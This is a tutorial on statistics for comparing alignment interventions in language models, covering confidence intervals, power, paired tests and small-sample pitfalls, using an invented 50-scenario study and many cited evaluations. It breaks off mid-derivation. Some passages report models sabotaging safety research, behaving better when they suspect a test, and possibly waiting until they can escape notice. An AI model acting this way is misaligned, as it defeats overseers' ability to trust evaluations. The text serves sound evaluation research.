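# Statistical standards for comparing alignment interventions in language models

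## What is being compared, and what can vary

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to reply to the text it receives. Alignment research tries to make such programs behave as their developers and users intend, for example by answering honestly or refusing to help with a crime. An alignment intervention is a change to a model's prompt, training or internal activations that is meant to improve its behaviour. People who propose an intervention usually claim that it works better than doing nothing, or better than something simpler. The evidence is a count of how often the model misbehaved under each condition, and these counts vary by chance even when the model has not changed.

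### Kinds of intervention

The prompt is the text that a model receives along with a request, and changing it takes almost no effort. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) proposes a prompt that makes a model narrate its ethical reasoning before it acts. Training alters the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its replies, often through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Activation steering adjusts the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes text, without changing the prompt or the weights. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used steering to restore honesty in models that they had first made dishonest with malicious instructions, and they checked how well the models kept their general abilities.

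Researchers also compare different kinds of intervention. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), steering at every layer beat prompting for the same traits on all three models when the steering strength varied from activation to activation, and on two of the three when the strength was constant. Prompting and steering work so differently that they can be compared only by the behaviour they produce, so the result depends a good deal on how that behaviour is scored.

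### From behaviour to a rate

An evaluation starts from a set of items, each a test question or scenario. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, they wrote scenarios in which the model is a research assistant inside an AI company. They varied the goal of the research, the type of work, whether the research would alter the tested model itself, and whether a user was present. A second language model played the user and made up the tools' output.

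Each condition being compared is called an arm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) counts everything about how the model runs as part of an arm: its weights, its sampling settings, and whether it reasons step by step before answering. Sampling matters because a model usually picks each next word at random, using probabilities it has computed, so it may answer the same item well once and badly the next time. A judge (a person, a program or another language model) decides whether each response counts as misbehaviour. The misbehaviour rate is the share of responses that do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios and calculated a misbehaviour rate for each model.

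### An invented example

Suppose a study has 50 scenarios, each of which gives a model an opportunity to cause harm. The model answers every scenario once in each of three arms. With no prompt, 15 of its 50 responses are harmful, a misbehaviour rate of 30%. With a direct, one-line instruction to avoid harm, 10 are harmful (20%). With the new intervention, a 200-word statement of principles, 6 are harmful (12%). Whoever wrote the statement would like to report that it beat the instruction by 8 percentage points.

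Both arms use the same scenarios, so their outcomes pair up:

| Invented data, number of scenarios | Harmful under the principles | Harmless under the principles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under the instruction | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Harmless under the instruction | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 6 | 44 | 50 |

The outcome is the same either way in 42 scenarios. The whole 8-point gap comes from the other eight, which split six to two in favour of the principles.

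### Which difference the study should estimate

Eight points is the difference in the invented sample. Behind it stands a true difference, and there is more than one candidate for that title. Write $p_A(x, m)$ for the probability that model $m$, in arm $A$, misbehaves in situation $x$. For the 50 scenarios and the one model at hand, the true average difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{items}} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left[p_{\text{instruction}}(x_i, m) - p_{\text{principles}}(x_i, m)\right].$$

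For a wider population it is

$$\Delta_{\text{population}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,m}\left[p_{\text{instruction}}(x, m) - p_{\text{principles}}(x, m)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $x$ ranges over all the situations that the claim concerns, and $m$ over all the models to which the claim applies, including those that a fresh training run of the same recipe would produce. The observed 8 points estimates both quantities. They differ in how far off the estimate is likely to be.

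In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) bases his statistical treatment of model testing on the population view, assuming that a test's questions are drawn at random from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), models both targets separately. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the given questions and generalized accuracy as performance on the broader universe of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

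*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the other half. Every rerun gives exactly 50%, so there is no uncertainty about the model's score on those problems. A new set of problems could still give a different score, because the mix of easy and hard ones could change.

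According to Ye, the narrower target is useful for reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed bank of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. Alignment studies are seldom like this, because researchers want a model to behave well in the situations its users bring, not just in, say, 50 scenarios written for the study.

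The population difference is therefore the right target for most alignment claims, and the researcher has to say which population. This is hard when a team wrote its scenarios by hand, because they are not a random sample from any population. Often the researcher can claim only that they represent other scenarios the same team might have written by the same procedure. The description also needs to include settings, such as whether the model reasons step by step. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version fine-tuned only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, the two were indistinguishable on a test of self-interested behaviour. With reasoning off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. A claim about "the effect of the training" therefore has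 no single true value to estimate if it omits the reasoning setting.

### The vocabulary of chance

The standard error is how far chance alone typically moves an estimate from the true value. In an example from Wang, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. The random choice of questions alone typically moves such a score by about 5, so chance could easily produce a gap of 2.

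A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Over many repeated studies, a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial from the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows the problem with leaving intervals out. It discusses a well-known paper that treated the variation in models' scores across 50 versions of a 100-question mathematics test as noteworthy. Chance alone could explain that variation, because it fell within the tutorial's confidence intervals, which account only for chance.

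The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. Suppose that the principles and the instruction in the invented study work equally well. Each of the eight scenarios on which the two arms disagree is then like a fair coin toss, and eight tosses split at least as unevenly as six to two, in either direction, about 29% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.29, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The p-value does not mean that there is a 29% chance that the two arms are equally good.

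Effect size is the magnitude of the difference, which can seem larger or smaller depending on whether it is expressed in absolute or relative terms. The principles lower the invented rate by 8 percentage points, or by 40% of its value under the instruction. Kaplan asks how to interpret a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, which is an increase of half a percentage point but also more than double the original rate.

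Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests had the customary 80% power only for shifts of at least 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The test would often have missed a real shift of 8 points, so a result of "no significant change" is weak evidence that nothing changed.

### What can vary

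A second run of the invented study could come out differently for several reasons.

| Source of variation | What would change in a second run |
|---|---|
| Items | Another 50 scenarios, just as suitable |
| Sampled answers | New responses from the same model to the same scenarios |
| Training runs | A new model from the same recipe, with a different training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) |
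| Judge | A different judge, or the same judge on a second reading |
| Researcher's choices | The wording of the prompts, the sampling settings, the rule for what counts as harmful |

Wang calls the variation in scores that comes from the choice of items "data noise" and the variation that comes from sampling answers "prediction noise". Repeating a test on the same items reveals only prediction noise, so a score that is stable across reruns may still be a poor guide to new situations. The balance between the two differs from test to test. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question consistently, but their accuracy varied a lot from question to question. On the other task, judging whether logical arguments were valid, they answered each question less consistently, and their accuracy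 varied less between questions.

The same model can give different results when a test is repeated. Kaplan asked each of 40 arms the same 180 self-interest questions twice, and the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Turning off random sampling does not remove all of this variation. ICLR's *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware and the test environment as causes. Kaplan also repeated one fine-tune on entirely harmful advice with a new training seed, and the two runs produced drops of 12.1 and 12.4 points. The agreement is reassuring for that recipe, but two runs give little basis for estimating the spread.

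Two studies give different estimates of how much noise the judge adds, partly because they measured different things. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared three language models as judges of 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall estimate, disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Kaplan attributes only 2 to 16% of the noise to the judge, but had one judge score the same replies twice, which can reveal inconsistency but not leniency. Kaplan was also measuring differences between arms, and a judge that is equally lenient towards both arms distorts a difference less than a rate.

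Of the sources of variation in the table, the researcher's choices are the easiest to overlook. In the sabotage study, the language model running the test could rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one scenario could produce several branches. Souly and colleagues therefore kept separate counts for the last branch, for any branch and for the average over branches. A less careful team could have picked one of the three after seeing the results. Messing cites a re-evaluation in which 31% of hypotheses tested with language-model labels led to wrong conclusions when the choice of model and prompt varied. Adding items does not solve this problem. In Messing's simulations, confidence intervals that left out the choice of judge and prompt narrowed as items accumulated, but the error stayed the same size, so the intervals became less trustworthy.

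### Why alignment is harder to test than capability

A test of mathematical skill gives most models plenty of successes and failures to count, but misbehaviour is often rare. A model that misbehaves in 0.4% of situations has about a four in five chance of showing no misbehaviour in 50 of them. *Narration-of-Thought* tested a new prompt on two published scenarios, one about blackmail and one about corporate espionage, and none of 48 responses was harmful, with or without the prompt. The researchers had correctly stated beforehand that such a result would leave the effect unmeasured and would not count against the prompt. They suspect that the scenarios had been public long enough for developers to train against them. The 30% rate in the invented study is much higher, which makes an effect easier to detect.

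New scenarios take a lot of work to build and check, which tends to keep the number of items small. To make their simulation convincing, Souly and colleagues reverse-engineered the tools of Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant. They then had people read some of the transcripts that the automatic grader had flagged for sabotage, and all the ones reviewed were false alarms.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that one developer's newer models misbehaved less but also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, and the investigators could not tell how much of the improvement was real. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, as direct evidence that this suspicion affects behaviour. Covert misbehaviour rose when the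 experimenters suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation and fell when they introduced the thought of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. In the invented study, 200 words about principles might alert the model to a test more than one line does. The principles would then look better than they are, and adding more scenarios would not fix this.

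Finally, people often want to conclude that something does not happen. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence" problem. Unlike in ordinary model testing, the researcher must show what a system will not do and must bound the worst case rather than report an average. Souly and colleagues confirmed no instances of sabotage but still warned that a model might hold back until it was confident of escaping notice. A difference between two average rates shows only how the interventions compare on average. Navaie even argues that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. By that standard, the six harmful responses that remain under the principles in the invented study deserve more attention than the 44 harmless ones.

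## How many test items are enough

In the hypothetical study, the principles outperformed the direct instruction by 8 percentage points on 50 scenarios. Whether 50 scenarios are enough depends on how much the measured gap would vary by chance with that many scenarios, and on how small a gap the researcher needs to detect.

### The standard error of a rate

Score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let $p$ be the true misbehaviour rate. The average score is then $p$. A harmful response lies $1-p$ away from that average and a harmless one lies $p$ away, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is

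$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent scores add, so the total of $n$ scores has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get a rate divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of what remains:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Because $p$ is unknown, researchers substitute the observed rate $\hat p$. This gives $\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80/50}$, or 5.7 points, for the instruction and 4.6 points for the principles.

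The formula holds even when some scenarios elicit harmful answers far more often than others, because one answer to one randomly drawn scenario is still harmful with the overall probability $p$. The standard error therefore accounts for chance in both the selection of scenarios and the sampling of answers, provided that the scenarios are independent draws from the population. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

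### The standard error of a difference

If the two arms had used separate sets of scenarios, their errors would be independent and their variances would add again:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{50} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{50}} \approx 0.073.$$

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore 8 ± 1.96 × 7.3 points, so the principles could be anywhere from about 6 points worse than the instruction to 22 points better. The arms in this invented example shared their scenarios, and comparing them scenario by scenario usually narrows the interval, but a reader who has only each arm's total cannot make that comparison.

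Charts often make a result look more certain than it is. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, an AI evaluation researcher at the Université de Montréal, complains that AI companies tend to draw error bars of one standard error in each direction. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, though readers assume they almost always do.

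A claim about a difference needs an interval for the difference, because checking by eye whether two 95% intervals overlap can mislead readers even when the intervals are correct. In the invented study, the usual interval is 17% to 43% for no prompt and 3% to 21% for the principles. These overlap, but the interval for the 18-point difference between the arms is roughly 2 to 34 points, which excludes zero.

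### Why the usual interval fails in small samples

For 6 harmful responses in 50, the normal interval runs from 3% to 21%. It should extend further above the observed 12% than below it, because the standard error would be 5.7 points if the true rate were 20% but only 3.1 points if it were 5%. The normal interval uses 4.6 points in both directions, so both of its limits are too low.

The problem grows as the observed rate approaches zero. With 50 items and three or fewer harmful responses, the lower end falls below 0%. With no harmful responses the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as though 50 clean answers had proved perfect safety. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both failures in real results from a tool-use test of 20 questions. (CLT stands for central limit theorem.)

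The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It keeps every candidate rate $p$ that lies close enough to the observed one, and it measures closeness by the standard error that $p$ itself would produce:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

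For 6 in 50, the interval is about 6% to 24%. It is always within 0% to 100%, and it still has a sensible width when the count is zero.

A Bayesian interval instead starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher believes about the rate before seeing any data. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible under the prior, then after $s$ harmful responses out of $n$, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. It also has a more direct meaning, because the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the prior.

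| Method | 95% interval for 6 harmful in 50 | 95% interval for 0 harmful in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.0% to 21.0% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 5.6% to 23.8% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 5.7% to 23.9% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson ("exact") | 4.5% to 24.3% | 0% to 7.1% |

The Clopper–Pearson method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary as a result.

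In alignment work, the normal interval is least reliable when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the true rate is 2% and many teams each test 50 scenarios. About 36% of the teams will see no misbehaviour, so their normal intervals will shrink to the single point zero and miss the true rate. Under the binomial distribution, this "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time, compared with about 92% for Wilson's interval.

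### What the simulations found

Coverage at one success rate proves little about a method in general, so Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates, evenly spread between 0% and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 artificial test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), which made 80,000 data sets, and they repeated the exercise five times. Then they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

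With 100 test items, 95% normal intervals covered the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended coverage throughout, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for estimating a single rate.

This design favours the Bayesian method because the simulated rates came from the same flat distribution that the method uses as its prior. A Bayesian interval has exactly the right average coverage when the rates follow its prior, but real misbehaviour rates cluster near zero. Bowyer and colleagues also reran the simulations with rates that did not match the prior. Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal interval and was often better. Wilson's interval also did well, and it had no such advantage because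 it uses no prior.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested a larger set of methods to choose the defaults for evalstats, a free program that analyses spreadsheets of AI test results. The simulations covered samples of 15 to 100 items, using both artificial data and small random subsets of real benchmark results. Wilson's interval was again the recommended method for a single yes-or-no rate. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in almost every case, and Arawjo advises strongly against them below 100 items, although statisticians have often suggested the bootstrap as a safe default. evalstats reports no statistics for samples of fewer than 15 items.

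The two studies disagree about paired yes-or-no data, where both arms answer the same items. Arawjo found that an adjusted interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose. When the arms answer separate groups of items, Arawjo has not yet validated any interval for the difference. Bowyer and colleagues tested that case and found that the normal interval's coverage was again well below its nominal level in small samples. They recommend drawing random values from each arm's Beta distribution, subtracting them, and taking the middle 95% of the differences.

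For the invented study, that recipe gives an interval of about −7 to +22 points, almost the same as the normal one. If the researcher accepts flat and independent priors, it also gives a probability of about 85% that the principles have the lower true rate. But those priors treat a 60-point effect as being as likely as a 2-point one, so a reader who expects most new prompts to make little difference should be less confident than that.

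There is little reason to use the normal interval for a rate, since Wilson's interval does no worse in large samples and takes a single function call in common statistical software. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the normal interval becomes safe, because that depends on the case. For the invented difference, however, the choice of method hardly matters. The interval is wide because 50 items carry little information, and narrowing it requires more information.

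### How many items a given difference needs

A researcher can work out the necessary number before collecting data. The difference reaches significance when it exceeds $z_{\alpha/2}$ standard errors, where $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ for the usual 5% threshold. The observed gap scatters around the true gap, so a true gap exactly at the threshold would reach significance only half the time. For 80% power the true gap has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Writing $z_\beta$ for that 0.84 and solving for the number of items per arm gives

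$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

If the true rates are 20% and 12%, then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.16 + 0.1056)}{0.08^2} \approx 326.$$

The same reasoning run backwards gives the power of a study whose size is already fixed. With $\Phi$ for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point,

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{\mathrm{SE}} - z_{\alpha/2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.08}{0.073} - 1.96\right) \approx 0.19.$$

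A study with 50 items per arm has about a 20% chance of detecting a real 8-point improvement. That chance rises to 34% with 100 items per arm and 59% with 200.

| True rate in one arm | True rate in the other | Items per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 77 |
| 30% | 20% | 291 |
| 20% | 12% | 326 |
| 20% | 16% | 1,445 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,316 |
| 0.9% | 0.4% | 4,051 |

These planning figures assume separate sets of items and use the normal approximation. Pairing usually lowers them. Many interventions look good against no prompt but uncertain against a direct instruction because the second comparison needs more items. In the first and third rows, the same principles need 77 items against no prompt and more than four times as many against a direct instruction. The last row uses the rates from Kaplan's example and requires 4,000 items per arm, which few alignment studies come near.

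The hardest part of the calculation is choosing the gap to detect. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) advises calculating the number of cases in advance from the smallest difference that would matter in practice, but adds that for many measures the field has not settled what that difference is. Alignment has the same problem, since a developer choosing between two prompts that cost nothing to deploy might care about a difference of 2 points, while one deciding whether to retrain a model might want 10.

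Researchers often calculate how many test items they need using the gap observed in a small pilot study. That gap is an uncertain estimate, and the larger study is meant to reduce that uncertainty. If the team went ahead only because the pilot looked promising, the pilot probably overestimates the true gap.

### Why small studies exaggerate

With 50 items per arm and rates near those in the example, the standard error is about 7.3 points, so the observed gap must exceed about 14 points (1.96 × 7.3) to reach significance. If the true gap is 8 points, a study can therefore reach significance only if it overstates the gap. Among the 19% of studies that reach significance, the average reported gap is about 18 points, more than twice the true gap. Statisticians call this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error.

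Suppose twenty teams each test an intervention on 50 scenarios, every intervention lowers the rate by 8 points, and only significant results are published. About four papers appear, and they report an average improvement of about 18 points, even though every team counted honestly. A later team that plans its study around an 18-point improvement will use about 77 items per arm or fewer, and will probably fail to confirm a real effect.

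With 326 items per arm, the significance threshold drops to 5.6 points, and the average significant result is about 9 points, close to the true effect of 8. A large study is therefore more likely to detect an effect and to estimate its size accurately. When a small study reports a large improvement, the lower end of its confidence interval is a better guide to planning than the point estimate.

### When nothing goes wrong

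Many alignment tests end with no misbehaviour at all. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean responses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in 50 leaves room for a rate of nearly 6%, and zero in 300 for a rate of 1%. The 7% in the table of intervals is higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper end, whereas the rule of three spends the whole 5% there.

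Even taken together, the 48 harmless responses in *Narration-of-Thought* are consistent with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 6%. A team would need about 3,000 independent scenarios, all with harmless responses, to rule out a rate above 0.1%, the failure rate in Navaie's example of a 99.9% score. Low rates can still matter at scale, since a 1% rate would affect 10,000 of every million conversations.

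Comparing two arms takes even more items. If neither arm misbehaves in 50 scenarios, either one could still be several points worse than the other. When the behaviour is rare, detecting an intervention that halves its rate takes roughly $47/p$ items per arm, where $p$ is the starting rate. At a starting rate of 0.4%, that is nearly 12,000 items per arm. Most teams cannot write that many serious scenarios, so they are better off testing situations in which the model misbehaves more often. The results apply only to those situations, but the test can at least detect a difference. Showing that an intervention makes no difference requires a different sample-size calculation.

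### A real small set

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Each of the 92 items is a pair of proposals, and the model must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. The estimate for human experts was 77%.

Fable 5's score of 60% on 92 pairs has a standard error of 5.1 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range, and Baig and colleagues describe it as only narrowly above chance. All the other models they tested were within two standard deviations of 50%. With 19 models in the chart, one score at the edge is not surprising.

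Baig and colleagues could check the human figure on only 85 pairs, so it also has a margin of error, about 9 points either way. If we treat the two figures as independent, the 17-point gap between the experts and Fable 5 has an interval of about 4 to 30 points. The experts are probably better, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

Smaller comparisons within the benchmark are weaker. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, which Baig and colleagues call a clear improvement. The formula for independent arms gives this 12-point gain an interval of about −2 to +26 points. Comparing the two settings pair by pair might narrow that interval. A similar 12-point gain appeared when the model scored proposals one at a time, but both gains came from the same 92 pairs, so the second is not fresh evidence about new proposals. Baig and colleagues also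 removed the question that had prompted the proposals and found that models improved by 17 points on 18 pairs, a difference of three pairs.

Dividing the test set makes estimates even less precise. According to the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong, Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The interval for that score is about 58% to 80%, which includes the human estimate. The announcement also reports 83% on a stricter measure of human agreement, but this measure could be computed for only 50 pairs.

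In a November 2026 rerun, reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang found one new model below chance and two others near chance. With 92 pairs, a score has to fall below about 40% before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation, and two models have to differ by about 14 points before an unpaired comparison can distinguish them. The rerun is therefore poor evidence that newer models judge research worse than Fable 5 did, and no evidence that they judge it better.

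All these margins are probably too narrow because the items are not fully independent. The 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs.

### Cost and depth

One objection is that no team can produce 326 serious scenarios, let alone 4,000, and that a team that tries will fill its set with shallow ones. Good test items do take a lot of money and expert time. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. McKinney and colleagues say the need for human review is one of the things that limit the number of cases. For the *TASTE* benchmark, four researchers rated each group of proposals for 90 minutes and then discussed them for 60. The whole project took about 90 hours of expert time, or about an hour for each pair that survived the filtering.

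That hour improved the labels in a way that a larger number of quick ratings could not. Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion, researchers who rated the same proposals agreed in their preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussing the proposals and keeping only high-confidence preferences raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score raised it further. Better labels also reduce the number of items needed. If random label errors halve the measured gap between two models, the researcher needs about four times as many items to detect it. Up to a point, labeling each item carefully can therefore take less work than adding more items.

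SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. It has 1,099 real proposals with labels inferred from reviewers' assessments, and experts judged 327 of them directly. A score on the full set has a margin of error of at most 3 points, compared with about 5 on the expert-judged subset. But the inferred labels are a less direct measure, since a model could agree with them for reasons that have little to do with soundness. Having both kinds of label lets researchers check one against the other. Alignment researchers could similarly use a large set of simple scenarios to measure the difference between interventions, and a small set of elaborate ones to see whether it holds up under more realistic conditions.

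Detailed scenarios do not make up for a small sample when the claim is about an average. Even fifty excellent ones leave a 14-point margin of error on the hypothetical difference. Other claims can rest on fewer scenarios. One confirmed act of sabotage in a realistic simulation proves that the model can commit sabotage, and no sample-size formula applies. Detecting a large effect, such as a drop in the rate from 30% to 12%, takes only 77 items per arm. Each scenario also has to be written only once, however many arms use it.

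Teams can also ask a language model to turn 50 scenarios into 500 by changing names and details. These variants resemble the originals, so they add much less information than 450 new scenarios would, and the formulas above would give standard errors that are far too small.

A team that can test only 50 scenarios should still publish its result, whether or not it is significant, because others can combine it with later data. The invented team could accurately write that the principles produced 8 points less harm than the instruction on these scenarios, with an interval from −6 to +22, but it could not claim that the principles work better, because the interval includes zero.

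## Repeated answers, shared questions and related questions

The formulas so far treat every response as a separate draw. They assume that each arm has its own scenarios, that the model answers each scenario once, and that no scenario resembles another. Few alignment studies meet these assumptions, because their arms usually share scenarios, the model often answers each scenario several times, and many scenarios are rewordings of others. The formulas usually understate the precision of a comparison when arms share scenarios, but they overstate precision when answers are repeated or scenarios are reworded. Miller gave formulas for all these cases in 2024, and judged that work on language-model evaluation had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments.

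### Two arms on the same scenarios

Some scenarios tempt a model more than others under any prompt. If a set happens to contain many tempting ones, both arms look worse, but the gap between them changes much less. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting within each scenario. Let $d_i$ be the instruction's score on scenario $i$ (1 if harmful, 0 if not) minus the principles' score. In the invented study the average of these differences is the same 8 points as before, but their variance is

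$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathrm{Var}(s_{\text{instruction}}) + \mathrm{Var}(s_{\text{principles}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_{\text{instruction}}, s_{\text{principles}}).$$

The covariance measures how far the two arms fail on the same scenarios. Both arms were harmful in 4 of the 50 scenarios, or 8%. If their failures were unrelated, that share would be about 20% × 12%, or 2.4%. The excess of 5.6 points is the covariance, so

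$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = 0.16 + 0.1056 - 2 \times 0.056 = 0.1536, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1536}{50}} \approx 0.055.$$

The standard error falls from 7.3 points to 5.5 without any new data. The 95% interval for the invented difference now runs from about −3 to +19 points, which still includes zero.

This calculation needs the result for each scenario, but many publications give only totals. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on a range of tests and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, so the ordinary error can serve as a rough substitute. For the instruction arm of the invented study, it is 5.7 points, close to the correct 5.5. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the substitute may be less accurate for misbehaviour. Miller would rather have researchers publish the paired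 differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

### McNemar's test

The invented difference is 1.44 paired standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.15 under the normal approximation. That approximation is poor here because all the information about the difference comes from the eight scenarios in which the arms disagree.

McNemar's test works with those eight scenarios alone. Its exact version is the coin-toss calculation that gave the study's first p-value, and it adds up the chances of every split at least as uneven as six to two:

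$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{8}{6} + \binom{8}{7} + \binom{8}{8}}{2^8} = 2 \times \frac{28 + 8 + 1}{256} \approx 0.29.$$

With eight disagreements, a seven-to-one split gives a p-value of 0.07, so only an eight-to-zero split would be significant at the 5% level.

A larger study needs a count of scenarios that takes pairing into account. Let $D$ be the share of scenarios in which the arms disagree and $\delta$ the true difference. For McNemar's test,

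$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{D} + z_\beta\sqrt{D - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.40 + 0.84 \times 0.392)^2}{0.08^2} \approx 194.$$

The two square roots differ because the significance threshold assumes no true difference, while the power calculation assumes a true difference of 8 points. Miller's sample-size formula uses the second variance throughout and gives 189 scenarios. Both figures are well below the 326 per arm that the unpaired design needs, or 652 different scenarios if the arms use separate sets.

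The saving depends on the two arms still disagreeing in 16% of scenarios, a figure based on only eight cases. If failures in the two arms were unrelated, the arms would disagree in about 27% of scenarios, and the paired study would need about 330 scenarios. A cautious team would plan for somewhat more than 194 scenarios.

### Several answers to each scenario

When a model answers the same scenario repeatedly, its responses reveal that scenario's own misbehaviour rate, $x_i$. The variance of a single score then splits into two parts:

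$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(x)}_{\text{between scenarios}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}_{\text{within scenarios}}.$$

These are the data noise and prediction noise that Wang distinguishes. Averaging $K$ answers to each of $n$ scenarios divides only the second part by $K$. Suppose that in the invented study the instruction's 20% rate has a between-scenario variance of 0.06 and a within-scenario variance of 0.10. Ten answers to each scenario then give

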